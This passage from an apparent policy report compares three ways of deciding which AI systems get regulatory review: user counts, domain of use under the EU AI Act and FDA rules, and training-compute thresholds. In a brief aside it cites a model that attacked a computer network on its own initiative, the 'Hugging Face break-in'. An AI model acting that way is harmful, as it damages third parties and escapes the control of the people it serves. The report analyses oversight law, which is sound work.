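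Such a developer would have to publish a "model behavior specification" within 120 days of the end of the month in which it met the threshold. The specification would set out the principles the system should follow, the rules that no user or business customer can override, and the order of priority when instructions conflict. An annex would cover how minors are protected from sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and unlawful contact, and would include the test evidence. The duty is limited to disclosure, with no examiner and no power to stop a release.

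Other duties in the draft do not depend on the number of users. After a transition period, a developer of a language model designed mainly for children would have to publish the specification before offering the model to anyone. The duties on catastrophic risk depend on research spending, even though the draft counts users for other purposes.

### A product that grows from 1 to 50 million

The laws can be compared using a hypothetical product that has 1 million monthly users in its launch month, month 0, grows by 38.5 per cent a month to reach 50 million in month 12, and then stays there. The comparison assumes that the product follows this curve in whichever territory each law counts users, that it falls within each law's definitions, and that one user in 500 is a registered business.

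| Line | Monthly count passes it | The law's own measure passes it | Duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: 100,000 monthly users | launch month | launch month | on passing the line |
| EU AI Act: 10,000 business users | month 5 | month 5 | only if the Commission designates the model |
| Ball's draft: 25 million users | month 10 | month 15 | by month 19 |
| DSA: 45 million users | month 12 | month 16 | month 22 at the earliest |

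The gaps in the lower half of the table come from averaging. In month 12 the product has 50 million users, but its twelve-month average is 14.7 million. The DSA figure is a six-month average, which passes 45 million in month 16. If the company publishes its count in months 6, 12 and 18, the first published figure above 45 million appears in month 18. If the Commission designates the product at once, the company would have four months to comply, until month 22. With a ten-month wait for designation, like ChatGPT's, the deadline would be month 32.

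Averaging user numbers over time prevents a brief surge of curious users from triggering a lasting duty, but it works worst for the fastest-growing products. If the product has the fault described earlier, which seriously harms one user in a million each month, it will have harmed about 680 people by the end of month 22.

Lowering the number shortens the wait without removing it, because a new product has no users before its release.

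### One user, or none

A review triggered by the number of users could come too late, because catastrophic harm does not have to build up gradually as more people use the model. One person who gets expert help with a pathogen could kill thousands while the model has only 500 customers. A model that attacks a computer network on its own initiative, as in the Hugging Face break-in, can do harm without any customers.

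In such cases the expected harm is still *N* × *h*, but *h* comes almost entirely from a tiny chance of an enormous loss. That chance depends on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, neither of which a user count measures.

The number of users has some effect on the risk of misuse. Suppose a model can help someone carry out a mass killing, and one user in 10 million has both the wish and the skill to use that help. If *p* is that proportion, the chance that *N* users include at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is about 10 per cent for 1 million users and more than 99 per cent for 50 million. But the formula assumes that users are a random sample of the population. Attackers choose their tools, so someone looking for help with a weapon could be among the first hundred users of an obscure model with weak safeguards.

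A model with openly downloadable weights may have no user count, because people can copy it and run it on their own machines without opening an account. Bommasani and colleagues note that the developer may not know how widely others use the model, and suggest that some other form of market monitoring may be necessary.

### Bringing the review forward

A forecast of user numbers could address the timing problem. Established companies can make one easily. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, it knows that the new model will have a vast audience on its first day. A law could therefore apply the existing product's user count to its successor and require the review before the switch. Ball's draft similarly requires an updated specification before material changes in features. Forecasts are much less reliable for newcomers, and even OpenAI's search feature almost quadrupled its European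 audience in about five months.

Staged release avoids the need to predict how many users a product will have. The developer opens the product to a limited group and may not exceed the threshold until a review is complete. Ball's draft contains a weaker version, which would require the companies that spend the most on research to describe any "staged access" in their safety frameworks, such as a limited preview followed by wider release once the model meets set criteria. Each company would choose its own criteria, and the stages would depend on the model's abilities and safeguards, not on a fixed number of users.

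A ceiling on users would also produce evidence about how often a product causes serious harm. If 100,000 people use it for a month and none is seriously harmed, then by a standard statistical rule the monthly rate is no more than about 3 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. At 50 million users, that could still mean 1,500 cases a month. A month without serious harm among 1 million users would lower that bound to 150. Each stage without serious harm therefore justifies a larger one, provided that somebody would notice the harm and that early users resemble later ones. They may well not if the first users are adult enthusiasts and the later ones include lonely teenagers.

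Steps could be far apart. With reviews at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, a product would go through only three on its way to 50 million. Reviews would still delay access, and in the worked example, a two-month hold at 10 million would keep out about 9 million people who would otherwise have joined. China's companion rules already include part of this system, requiring one assessment at launch and another at the user threshold, but they set no higher step and let a service keep growing while officials read the report.

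None of these replies helps when a single user could cause a catastrophe. A limited preview lowers the odds that an attacker gets access, especially if the developer checks who the users are, but a month without incident among 100,000 people is almost no evidence about an event that one person in 10 million would cause. A model that is dangerous inside the laboratory could do harm before even the first stage of release.

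### Harms that grow with the audience

The number of users is a good guide to harms that are small for each person but affect many people in much the same way. Examples include emotional dependence, bad health advice, leaks of private conversations and exposure of minors to sexual content. Influence on elections also fits, because a one-point shift matters only if it happens to a great many voters. So does publishers' loss of readers to AI answers, which Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover because the DSA lists media pluralism among the interests at stake.

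Even for these harms, the total depends on the harm per user as well as on *N*. A companion app with 50,000 devoted teenage users may do more damage than a translation tool with 50 million. The DSA's user threshold for search engines and platforms is 450 times China's threshold for companions. The two thresholds would correspond to the same total harm if a companion did 450 times as much harm per user. Nobody has measured that ratio, but companions plausibly do more harm per user, and a sensible user threshold has to vary with what people use the system for.

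## Domain of use

A domain-of-use trigger depends on what people will use a system for, regardless of its size or audience. The EU's AI Act applies this trigger to 25 listed uses, including hiring, exam marking and border control, and to AI that keeps certain products safe. US medical device law also uses this trigger but goes further: an official must agree before most AI devices can be sold.

### Why context matters

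A model with the same error rate can do more harm in one use than in another. Suppose a language model misreads one document in 50. If a company uses it to sort old meeting notes, somebody occasionally can't find a file. If the company uses it to screen 10,000 job applications, it misjudges about 200 people, most of whom will never learn why they heard nothing. If a hospital uses it to pick out urgent cases from 10,000 pathology reports, some of the roughly 200 errors could be fatal.

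A regulator could not set a sensible pass mark for a model without knowing what it will be used for. A two per cent error rate is excellent for some jobs and disqualifying for others, and often the fair comparison is with the people who do the job now. Older safety regimes also tie approval to use. US regulators approve drugs for stated conditions and doses, certify aircraft designs for flight within stated limits, and clear medical devices for an intended use.

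The AI Act lists factors that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, these include whether the people affected can opt out of the outcome, whether they have much less power than whoever uses the system, whether a human can override it, and how easily somebody can reverse a mistake. Most of these factors depend on the setting, so testing the model alone would not reveal them.

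The trigger can also be applied early, because a company usually knows what a product is for before building it. It spares most harmless systems, since most software has no listed use. Verification is harder, because the law relies heavily on the company's own description of the product.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

The AI Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next class down is "high-risk", and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as such.

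The first route is for products. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Section A of Annex I covers toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices, among others. Section B covers cars, trains, ships and aircraft, to which the AI Act's requirements apply only through each sector's own rules.

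In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which moved machinery from Section A to Section B and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The second route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
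|---|---|
| Biometrics | identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | safety components in electricity, water and road traffic |
| Education | deciding admissions, marking work, watching for cheating |
| Employment | filtering applications, deciding promotions and dismissals |
| Essential services | judging benefit claims, credit scoring, pricing life insurance |
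| Law enforcement | lie detectors, judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration | assessing travellers' risk, helping to examine asylum claims |
| Justice and democracy | helping judges apply the law, influencing how people vote |

The Commission can add a use without new legislation, but only within these eight areas and only if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

### What a conformity assessment checks

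Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider, normally the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment. This is a demonstration that the system meets the Act's requirements, which are mostly about how the company built and documented it. The provider must:

- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them;
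- use training and test data that are relevant and representative, and check them for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- give the organisations that use the system proper instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it;
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Unlike the Chinese chatbot standard, the Act does not set numerical pass marks for these. It leaves the detail to technical standards, and a company that follows the official ones is legally presumed to comply.

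For seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses the system itself through "internal control", which involves no outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. It checks its quality management system and the technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and, for most uses, registers the system in an EU database.

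Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied the official standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do assessments. If suitable standards don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use the notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

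Products are assessed under the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. This often involves a notified body, but some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI does not remove this option, provided that the standards applied also cover the AI requirements.

The result is odd if the aim is to put the strongest review where failure would be worst. A company could assess its own safety software for an electricity grid, while a maker of emotion-recognition software might need an outside assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

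### The exemption for "no significant risk"

Under Article 6(3), a system with a use on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act treats a system as meeting this test if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions but doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that puts CVs into a uniform format, for example, would probably be exempt.

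A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets any of the four conditions. Profiling includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody's performance, behaviour or reliability, which most software that ranks applicants, borrowers or suspects does. The exemption is therefore narrower than it appears, at least for the systems that worry people most.

The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Angene (2026) concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may therefore be high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

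The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in the EU database. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still register the system and state which of the four conditions it relies on, but it no longer has to summarize its grounds. This will make it harder for journalists and rival companies to spot a doubtful claim.

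### What the Omnibus postponed

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows how late the standards are. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

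The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving companies guidelines on classification, and published only a draft, on 19 May. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the delay helped speed the Omnibus through, and more than 110 EU businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

The delay has a lasting effect because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the rules start. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so the exemption may not protect many products for long. How long it lasts depends largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030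 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Medical devices, where an official decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised devices that use AI since the 1990s. Most low-risk devices need no review. For a moderate-risk device, the company usually has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor goes through a procedure called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, normally with clinical evidence. In all three procedures, the company must wait for the FDA's decision before it can sell the device.

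The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025 and was growing by over 200 a year, with about three quarters of the entries in radiology. Regulators can therefore review AI on this scale. But well over nine in ten of those devices came through the equivalence route, in which the FDA compares a product with an older one. A tool that finds lung nodules on scans has a clear task, a known error rate and many predecessors, which makes it about the easiest kind of AI to review.

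Developers want to retrain their models regularly, which was a problem for the FDA because its usual rules require a new submission when a company significantly modifies a device. In December 2022 Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans", in which a company's original application describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The usual rules still apply to any other change.

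The AI Act similarly requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

Such plans suit a device with one job. A company can say in advance that it will retrain a nodule detector on scans from new hospitals and accept the new version only if it misses no more nodules than the old one. A plan for the next version of a general model would be much harder to write, since even its developer may not know what new abilities it will have. If a device company builds on somebody else's general model, the supplier may replace that model on its own schedule. The device company would have to keep using a fixed version or get the FDA to accept a plan that covers the switch.

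### One model in three jobs

A single general model that its developer sells both as a chatbot and as a service for other companies to build on would face quite different rules in each of three jobs.

| Use | Review in the EU | Start of the AI Act's duties | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | self-assessment | 2 December 2027 | none |
| Diagnosing disease from scans | notified body | 2 August 2028 | FDA |
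| Writing code | none | never | none |

A software company uses the model to build a hiring tool that ranks applicants. Annex III lists this use, and the exemption is unavailable because the tool profiles people. The software company, as provider, does the self-assessment, and a national authority supervises it. If the model's developer sold the same tool, the Commission's AI Office would be the supervisor instead.

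Classification is harder when an employer pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot. The EU AI Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this in effect a presumption and thinks it may set a high bar, since many providers openly promote their general products for recruitment. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

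If the developer excludes hiring clearly and everywhere, responsibility can pass to the employer. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original developer normally has to help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm that ranks applicants with a chatbot could therefore be required to carry out an assessment without the means to do so, and it might well not know about the requirement.

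**Diagnosis.** A second company uses the model to detect disease in scans. EU device law already requires a notified body to review diagnostic software of this kind. From August 2028 that review will also cover the AI Act's requirements. In the United States the company needs the FDA's authorisation. US law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can check the basis of its advice themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

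The chatbot itself is usually not a medical device in either place, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because classification under device law also depends mainly on the purpose for which the maker offers the product. A specialist tool with 500 users can therefore face a stricter medical review than a chatbot that gives health advice to far more people.

**Code.** A third company sells the model as a programming assistant. Writing software is not on the list, so the Act's high-risk rules don't apply unless the assistant also does something on the list, such as rating the programmers who use it. This is sensible for most coding tools. But the skills that let a model find and fix a flaw in a program also help it break into one, and of the three jobs, coding is the closest to the cyberattacks that US frontier laws treat as a catastrophic risk.

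### Uses nobody declares

A general model's technical documentation will not describe the attacks that people plan to carry out with it. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside a system's intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse in their assessments, but the potential for misuse doesn't put a system in the high-risk class. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had chosen to use a model for that purpose.

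The draft guidelines on general systems could bring a chatbot into the high-risk class because employers might use it for hiring, and its provider would then have to assess it. But only the purposes in Annexes I and III count, and these don't include designing a pathogen, so the possibility of that use would not bring a chatbot into the class.

The comparison with drugs also has a weakness here. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition the regulator never considered, and the law allows this partly because a trained person controls the patient's access to the drug. Most users of a general model have no such intermediary and rely instead on the model's own safeguards, which a review of its declared uses might hardly test.

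Defenders of use-based rules can reply that a law against unfair hiring software hasn't failed if it doesn't prevent biological attacks, because it wasn't designed to. Other laws cover such dangers, including the US state laws on catastrophic risk and the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which rely mainly on training compute.

This is a good defence of the high-risk list, but it implies that domain of use can't be the only trigger. EU legislators came to the same view. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses, and according to European Parliament Research, the Council and Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models.

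When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, one of his objections was that the bill ignored whether a system would operate in a high-risk environment. That would be a serious flaw in a law about hiring or credit, but it matters much less for the mass-casualty harms in SB 1047, because a model that can give expert help with a weapon is dangerous wherever a malicious person can reach it. The main exception is critical infrastructure, where the setting can turn an ordinary malfunction into a disaster. The EU requires only self-assessment in that area.

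European legislators recently wrote a rule about harmful uses that does not depend on what the provider declares. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A legislature could write a review trigger for help with weapons in the same terms. Somebody would then have to find out, before release, what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

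## Training compute

EU and US lawmakers rely mainly on training compute to decide which general models to scrutinize. A developer must notify the European Commission if its model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, and frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply above 10^26. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, though neither threshold measures danger.

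### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training shows the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make the prediction, then about twice as much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

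*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but 38 per cent of the American one.

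Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released a year later, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, so *P* is 32 billion. With 15.5 trillion tokens, the total comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30 per cent of the EU threshold and 3 per cent of the American one. Using the full trillion parameters in the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25, far above the EU threshold.

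The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 370,000 hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At the same speed and utilisation, a developer would reach 10^25 operations by running 2,600 of these chips for 90 days, and 10^26 by running 26,000 for the same period.

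### The EU presumption

The Commission's guidelines set a low compute threshold for general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2 are both far above the compute threshold.

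The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and places it in the systemic-risk class. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers allocate computing power well in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone can test it. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

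The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent either way. A company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith and stay below the threshold even if the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. A margin that wide would be hard to defend if crossing the threshold kept a product off the market, but it matters less when the immediate result is a notification and more testing.

A provider can argue in its notice to the Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Its most promising argument is that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by actual or forecast test results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

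This procedure partly compensates for the fixed threshold as the technology advances, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would have had a weak case in 2024, when Llama was near the frontier, but might have a good one now.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts, and its responsibilities include model classification. A model like Kimi K2 could be classified as systemic-risk only in this way, unless later training raised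 its total training compute above 10^25 FLOP.

A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and it must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation protects against a capable model that used little compute, but only if somebody notices the model, because its developer doesn't have to send notice before training finishes, as a large model's developer does.

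### What counts towards the total

Under the AI Act, a developer must add up the compute used for the main training run (pre-training), for later work that improves the model, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, and for generating artificial training data that are not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model from which the new model learns. Developers clearly could use this last exclusion to avoid the rules.

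Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training compute. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of among general models. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to recalculate a cumulative count often. These figures predate most "reasoning" models, whose developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers, so the EU's broader count suits those models better.

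The compute a company uses in later work on its own model counts toward the same total. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 for another 7 × 10^24 operations, the model would have reached the threshold without a new pre-training run. Providers whose models start below 10^25 operations therefore have to keep counting compute after release.

A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU threshold for a whole new model. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, a default cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations applies.

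The Commission concedes that few modifications come near these amounts and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can greatly increase the risk with a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the one-third rule is a poor way to find such changes.

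### Duties without approval

A provider in the systemic-risk class has four additional duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
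- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties also apply to openly released models. But Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, because it released the model before the duties took effect in August 2025.

The provider evaluates its own model and may release it without waiting for the European Commission to approve the results. Companies that follow the voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, as the Commission explains in its instructions for submitting documents.

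However, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The EU therefore requires a self-assessment, which officials may follow with their own examination, but most models could reach the market without an official examination.

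The rules also cover some models that outsiders never use directly. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps its developer's researchers may fall outside this definition, even if it is the developer's most capable.

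The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for hiring software and medical devices but left these duties on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

### The US threshold at 10^26

The US figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and what their safety tests had found.

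Heim and Koessler note that the order pressured companies to run those tests and secure the weights, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible, but it did not require them to do either. The general threshold was meant for future models, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

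California's legislature had meanwhile adopted the same number in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article. SB 53, which California did enact, counts the compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so it can have that status before the model exists.

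That status carries light duties. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any restrictions on use. This report takes little work to write and contains almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue have to provide the safety content. Their risk summaries must include the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. These developers must also publish and follow a general safety framework, but they write it themselves.

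New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold for similar disclosures. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but faster incident reporting does not add to pre-release review. Illinois also uses 10^26, but its annual audit is not tied to a model's release. None of the three states requires a developer to wait for an official's decision before releasing a model.

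A new model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would therefore trigger the full set of systemic-risk duties in Europe and no duty under these state laws. Heim and Koessler describe this as a choice between covering current frontier models and covering only later ones. In mid-2024, they placed the most capable models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold covered these models, in which developers had begun to see warning signs of dangerous abilities. The US threshold covered only models trained with more compute than these, which spared existing products but risked missing a dangerous one.

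Neither threshold stays close to the frontier for long. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 20 months.

### The case for a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds do not argue that compute measures risk well. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy". Three loose links connect compute to risk. Compute predicts a model's error on text it has not seen, a relationship known as a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring greater capability, which tends to bring greater risk, partly because people can misuse the model for more and partly because they rely on it more.

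Supporters of using compute as an initial filter argue that it is simple to measure and known earlier than better measures of risk. A law that requires safety tests has to specify which models to test, so it can't use the test results to choose them. It can't use the number of users either, because nobody knows that before release. Compute is a single number that companies already calculate for their budgets, and they know it early enough to protect the model's weights from theft during training.

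Outsiders can also check training compute. Most developers need a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, and its operator can see how many chips ran and for how long. The operator does not need to see the training data or the model's design, which a company would be reluctant to reveal.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also argues that particular abilities can appear abruptly as compute grows, even though error falls smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts an almost correct sum as wrong. The paper responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because weapon instructions that almost work are much less dangerous than instructions that do. If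 new abilities can appear without warning, it makes sense to examine models larger than any before most closely.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to critics published after Newsom's veto, defends compute thresholds from the perspective of start-ups. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which are dangerous abilities that models do not yet have but may soon acquire. If these appear first in the largest models, regulators can test everything above a threshold and restrict only the models that do badly. If the tests find nothing, regulators can raise the threshold before the next generation arrives. Measuring danger directly, as some critics prefer, would require testing every new model, which the article calls "a death knell for many startups".

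Testing would add proportionally more to the cost of a small training run than a large one. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the same rate, a run of 10^24 operations would cost $700,000. If a thorough set of tests for dangerous abilities cost $200,000, it would add about 29 per cent to the computing bill for the smallest run and about 0.3 per cent to the bill for the largest.

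The claim that only rich companies bear the burden is therefore much stronger for the US threshold than for the EU one. A well-funded start-up could already afford a $7 million training run in 2024. Heim and Koessler also report that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that trend has continued, the same run now costs a little over $3 million.

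All these authors attach a condition to their support. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more reversible the duty should be. They think compute can justify notification, testing and temporary precautions, but a company should be able to drop the precautions if tests show they aren't needed. The EU rules mostly meet this condition, because a successful rebuttal ends the extra duties. Compute also triggers a duty to reduce risks, but Heim and Koessler think the code of practice can tie particular safeguards to test results. The California law meets the condition more easily because it requires so little, but it prescribes no test for the models its filter selects.

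### Objections and replies

Bommasani and colleagues would use compute at most as an initial filter, partly because models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it. Heim and Koessler raise the same problem for specialised biological models, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general ones. The 2023 order dealt with this through its separate threshold of 10^23. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether that was wise, because scaling laws are less well established in biology, data quality matters more, and so many laboratories can afford a training run of that size that a regulator might struggle to oversee them all.

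Compute also does not show how a developer will distribute a model or who will depend on it. This is a serious defect for harms that grow with the number of users, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. It matters less for the harms that the US laws address, because a single user could cause one.

Bommasani and colleagues also warn that legislators may have to change the threshold very often as training becomes more efficient. Supporters answer that a law can provide for updates. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. But the Commission has so far moved slowly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure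 to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026, tens of models seemed likely to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change.

It is unclear whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better training methods let a smaller run produce the same dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower it. But models of a given size may prove harmless, and cheaper computing brings small companies over a fixed threshold, which are reasons to raise it. A single number can't meet both needs, so a legislator who raises it to relieve start-ups has to rely on designation, or something like it, to catch capable models that used less compute.

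The report's remaining objections concern what the training compute total leaves out. Developers increasingly improve results by giving a trained model more computing power when it answers a question. This inference compute is not counted in the training total. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which complicates the accounting. The Commission addresses the accounting problem with a long list of what to include and exclude. Heim and Koessler argue that small errors hardly matter when the largest runs grow fourfold a year. Their argument is reasonable for companies at the frontier, which will be over the threshold however they count, but not for a developer at 9 × 10^24 operations.

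To account for inference, Transformer suggests either counting that compute too or covering any model that performs about as well as those above the threshold, as earlier versions of SB 1047 did. The first option is hard to apply before release because a user can let the same model think for a second or for a day. Under the second, a developer would have to test its model, or at least forecast its abilities, to learn whether the law required testing. The article calls this second option "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as better than waiting for a perfect rule.

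## Assessed dangerous capabilities

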